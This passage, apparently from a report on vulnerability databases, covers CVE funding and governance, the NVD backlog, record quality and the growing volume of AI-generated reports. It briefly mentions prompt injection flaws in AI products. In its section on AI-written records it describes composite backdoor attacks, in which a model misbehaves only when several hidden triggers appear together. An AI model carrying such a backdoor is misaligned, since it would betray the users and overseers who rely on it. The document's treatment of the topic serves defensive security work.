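The US government has always been CVE's only funder. In April 2025, MITRE revealed that its contract to run the programme was about to expire with no renewal in place. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the $57.8 million contract had an option to continue until 16 March 2026. CISA used that option at the last minute, extending the contract by 11 months. MITRE's statement that day, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), covered CWE as well as CVE, so a lapse could also have affected the weakness entries for prompt injection.

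Other organisations started preparing to do without the programme. Some of its supporters set up a CVE Foundation to look at other ways of running it, the EU's cybersecurity agency developed its own identification system, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply failed.

In January 2026, the CVE Board heard that funding would not run out at the next deadline, in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) then reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that CVE had apparently become a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the programme had previously competed for leftover money.

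The evidence for this protection is weaker than the headline suggests, because it comes from unnamed sources and from Allor's understanding of the change. CISA itself has said only that the programme is "fully funded". The contract is secret, so nobody outside CISA and MITRE can check. One board member has asked to see it at several meetings, and MITRE has refused each time. The 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

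In June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported on a planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law. By August, officials were warning against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. Board members had raised a similar concern about draft legislation in January. The programme is still working out which language model flaws deserve a CVE number, so a law that fixed the definition of a vulnerability now could make it hard to add new kinds of flaw later.

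People also disagree about who should run CVE in the long term. CISA argues that private organisations would have conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a successor that other countries would help to fund and operate. CISA's point about shareholders doesn't apply to that proposal, because governments don't have shareholders. The agency also has an obvious interest in keeping the programme. But moving away from CVE completely would be difficult for anyone, since even the EU's vulnerability database is based on CVE numbers.

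### Who advises on ATT&CK

MITRE also set up an ATT&CK Advisory Council in February 2026 to advise on matters such as strategy, quality standards and the project's long-term survival. MITRE calls the council independent, but two of its 12 members work for MITRE, including the head of ATT&CK. Six come from companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, Recorded Future, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. The other four come from a bank, a hospital company, CISA and a university.

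Security companies build products around ATT&CK, and a change to the catalogue could make those products look better or worse. The council has no governing authority, which limits the harm a self-interested member could do. This also lets MITRE ignore the bank and the hospital company, the two members most likely to represent the people who have to use the catalogue.

### The National Vulnerability Database falls behind

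A CVE record can be very short. For years, NIST staff added details to each one in the NVD, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. A backlog built up from early 2024, and on 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to analyse every record.

NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVE records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but new records arrived faster than its staff could analyse them. Infosecurity Magazine gives an average of 132 new records a day in 2025 and 174 a day in early 2026. By 18 September the 2026 total had passed 67,000, which implies about 310 a day since mid-April.

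In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams expected about 50,000 CVE records in 2026, but the programme passed that number with months of the year left. CVEForecast.org now projects 96,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). If NIST matched its record 2025 output, it could analyse fewer than half of them.

NIST's notice may overstate the growth in submissions, which NIST says rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The CVE programme published about 18,300 records in 2020 and 48,171 in 2025, an increase of 163%. NIST may have counted submissions in some other way, but the 2025 figure is 263% of the 2020 figure, which suggests a calculation mistake. News stories were still repeating the 263% in September.

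Under the new rules, NIST gives priority to records that meet certain criteria. The first is that CISA lists the flaw as one attackers are known to exploit (The Hacker News, 2026). The notice also refers to a definition of critical software. Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for analysis. It did the same with backlogged records from before March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record, which it will do if it has time.

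Flaws in small AI products will probably end up in the lowest category. OpenHuman, the desktop assistant that could leak email, is unlikely to count as critical software, so NIST would look at a similar flaw only if attackers were known to be using it. Otherwise, developers would have to rely on whatever the CNA had written.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. This saves work but removes a second opinion. For example, a NIST analyst might have questioned GitLab's odd integrity rating for its prompt injection flaw, but now someone would have to notice the problem and ask NIST about it.

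### What decades of records look like

CVE is 27 years old, and the dates in its older records don't have a consistent format. The CVE Board discussed a plan to standardise them, starting on 16 February 2026. The meaning of the records wouldn't change, but many would appear as recently modified. A researcher who used the "last modified" date to measure how well people maintain CVE would see a burst of activity that February and might mistake it for real corrections.

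Missing information is a bigger problem than untidy dates. In September, CISA published a plan for what it calls a "Quality Era" in the CVE program, and Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, asked several experts about it. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said his industry had been working around quality problems in CVE for decades. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on software identifiers, supported everything in the plan but complained that a large and growing share of new records have no identifier that a computer can match to a product.

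Alrich's group works on this problem, so he may think it more important than others do, but he has a point. If a company's software can't match a record to the programs on its computers, someone has to do it by hand, and nobody will do that for hundreds of new records a day. NIST used to fill some of this gap with its product lists, but now does so for fewer records.

These problems are hard to measure. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that many of the measures CISA proposes could be calculated today but aren't shared publicly. CISA's proposed measures include the share of records that meet a quality standard and how often records need correction, but the plan sets no targets or deadlines. The CVE Consumer Working Group's *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*, still a draft, is more practical. It starts with the tasks people use CVE for, identifies the information each task needs,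 and defines a way to measure each kind of failure.

A database can also mislead when every record in it is accurate, because some incidents are left out. The VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents described in a shared vocabulary, comes with a warning that disclosure laws skew its sample. If hospitals have to publish their data breaches and law firms don't, hospitals will look more careless even if both lose data equally often. Checking the existing entries wouldn't correct this, because the law firms' unpublished breaches would still be missing.

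### Records and reports written by AI

Language models are now adding to the workload of the people who maintain these databases. The CVE Board has discussed a rising number of low-quality or unconfirmed reports. Participants at the CVE Program's July conference on AI said the pace was hard to sustain and that automation had given them only limited relief, according to the *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

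Receiving more reports can lead a maintainer to find fewer real flaws, even when some of the extra reports are real. Suppose a maintainer used to receive 100 reports a month, 20 of them real, and now receives 1,000, of which 40 are real. Twice as many real flaws are reported, but the maintainer has to check 25 reports on average to find each one, instead of five. If the maintainer still only has time for 100 reports and picks them at random, the number of real flaws found falls from 20 to about four.

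AI also helps with some of the writing. Participants at the conference said that it let them prepare CVE descriptions faster. The CVE Board agreed to develop guidelines on AI because CNAs were probably already using it. The board itself used an AI tool to write the first draft of its January 2026 minutes, which people then reviewed and edited. The minutes end with a note disclosing this and a request that readers report mistakes. A similar note on CVE records would let researchers check whether AI-written descriptions contain more errors than others.

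The 2024 copy of Awesome LLMSecOps shows what can go wrong without that kind of review. One entry describes a repository called CBA as "Consciousness-Based Authentication for LLM Security", but CBA stands for "composite backdoor attacks", in which a model misbehaves only when several hidden triggers appear together. Another entry lists BadActs, a defence against backdoors, as a backdoor attack, so a developer looking for such a defence would skip it.

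Both descriptions look like guesses based on the project's name. Language models often make this kind of mistake, but so do people in a hurry, and the list has no information on how its owner wrote the entries. Opening the link would have exposed the error in about a minute.

### What more money could fix

Paid staff could correct most of these errors by checking every link in a volunteer guide, adding missing software identifiers and rechecking old records. The Agent Incident Registry was able to have a second person review every record because a company was paying for the work, while AVID, which relies on outside contributors, has stayed small.

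NIST's output rose by 45% but its backlog remained, which suggests that hiring more people to tidy up records afterwards has limits. Getting CNAs to write complete records in the first place would probably be cheaper, since a vendor already knows which versions of its product have the flaw, while a NIST analyst has to find out.

Funding helps less with gaps that come from the subject itself. Vendors can change hosted models at any time, so testers would have to keep checking whether an old prompt injection still works, whereas a wrong date in a CVE record only needs correcting once.

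Unreported failures are harder still to record, because paid staff can't find a leak that the victim never mentioned. If a law forced some companies to report, the database would over-represent the kinds of company the law covered, a problem the VERIS Community Database already has.
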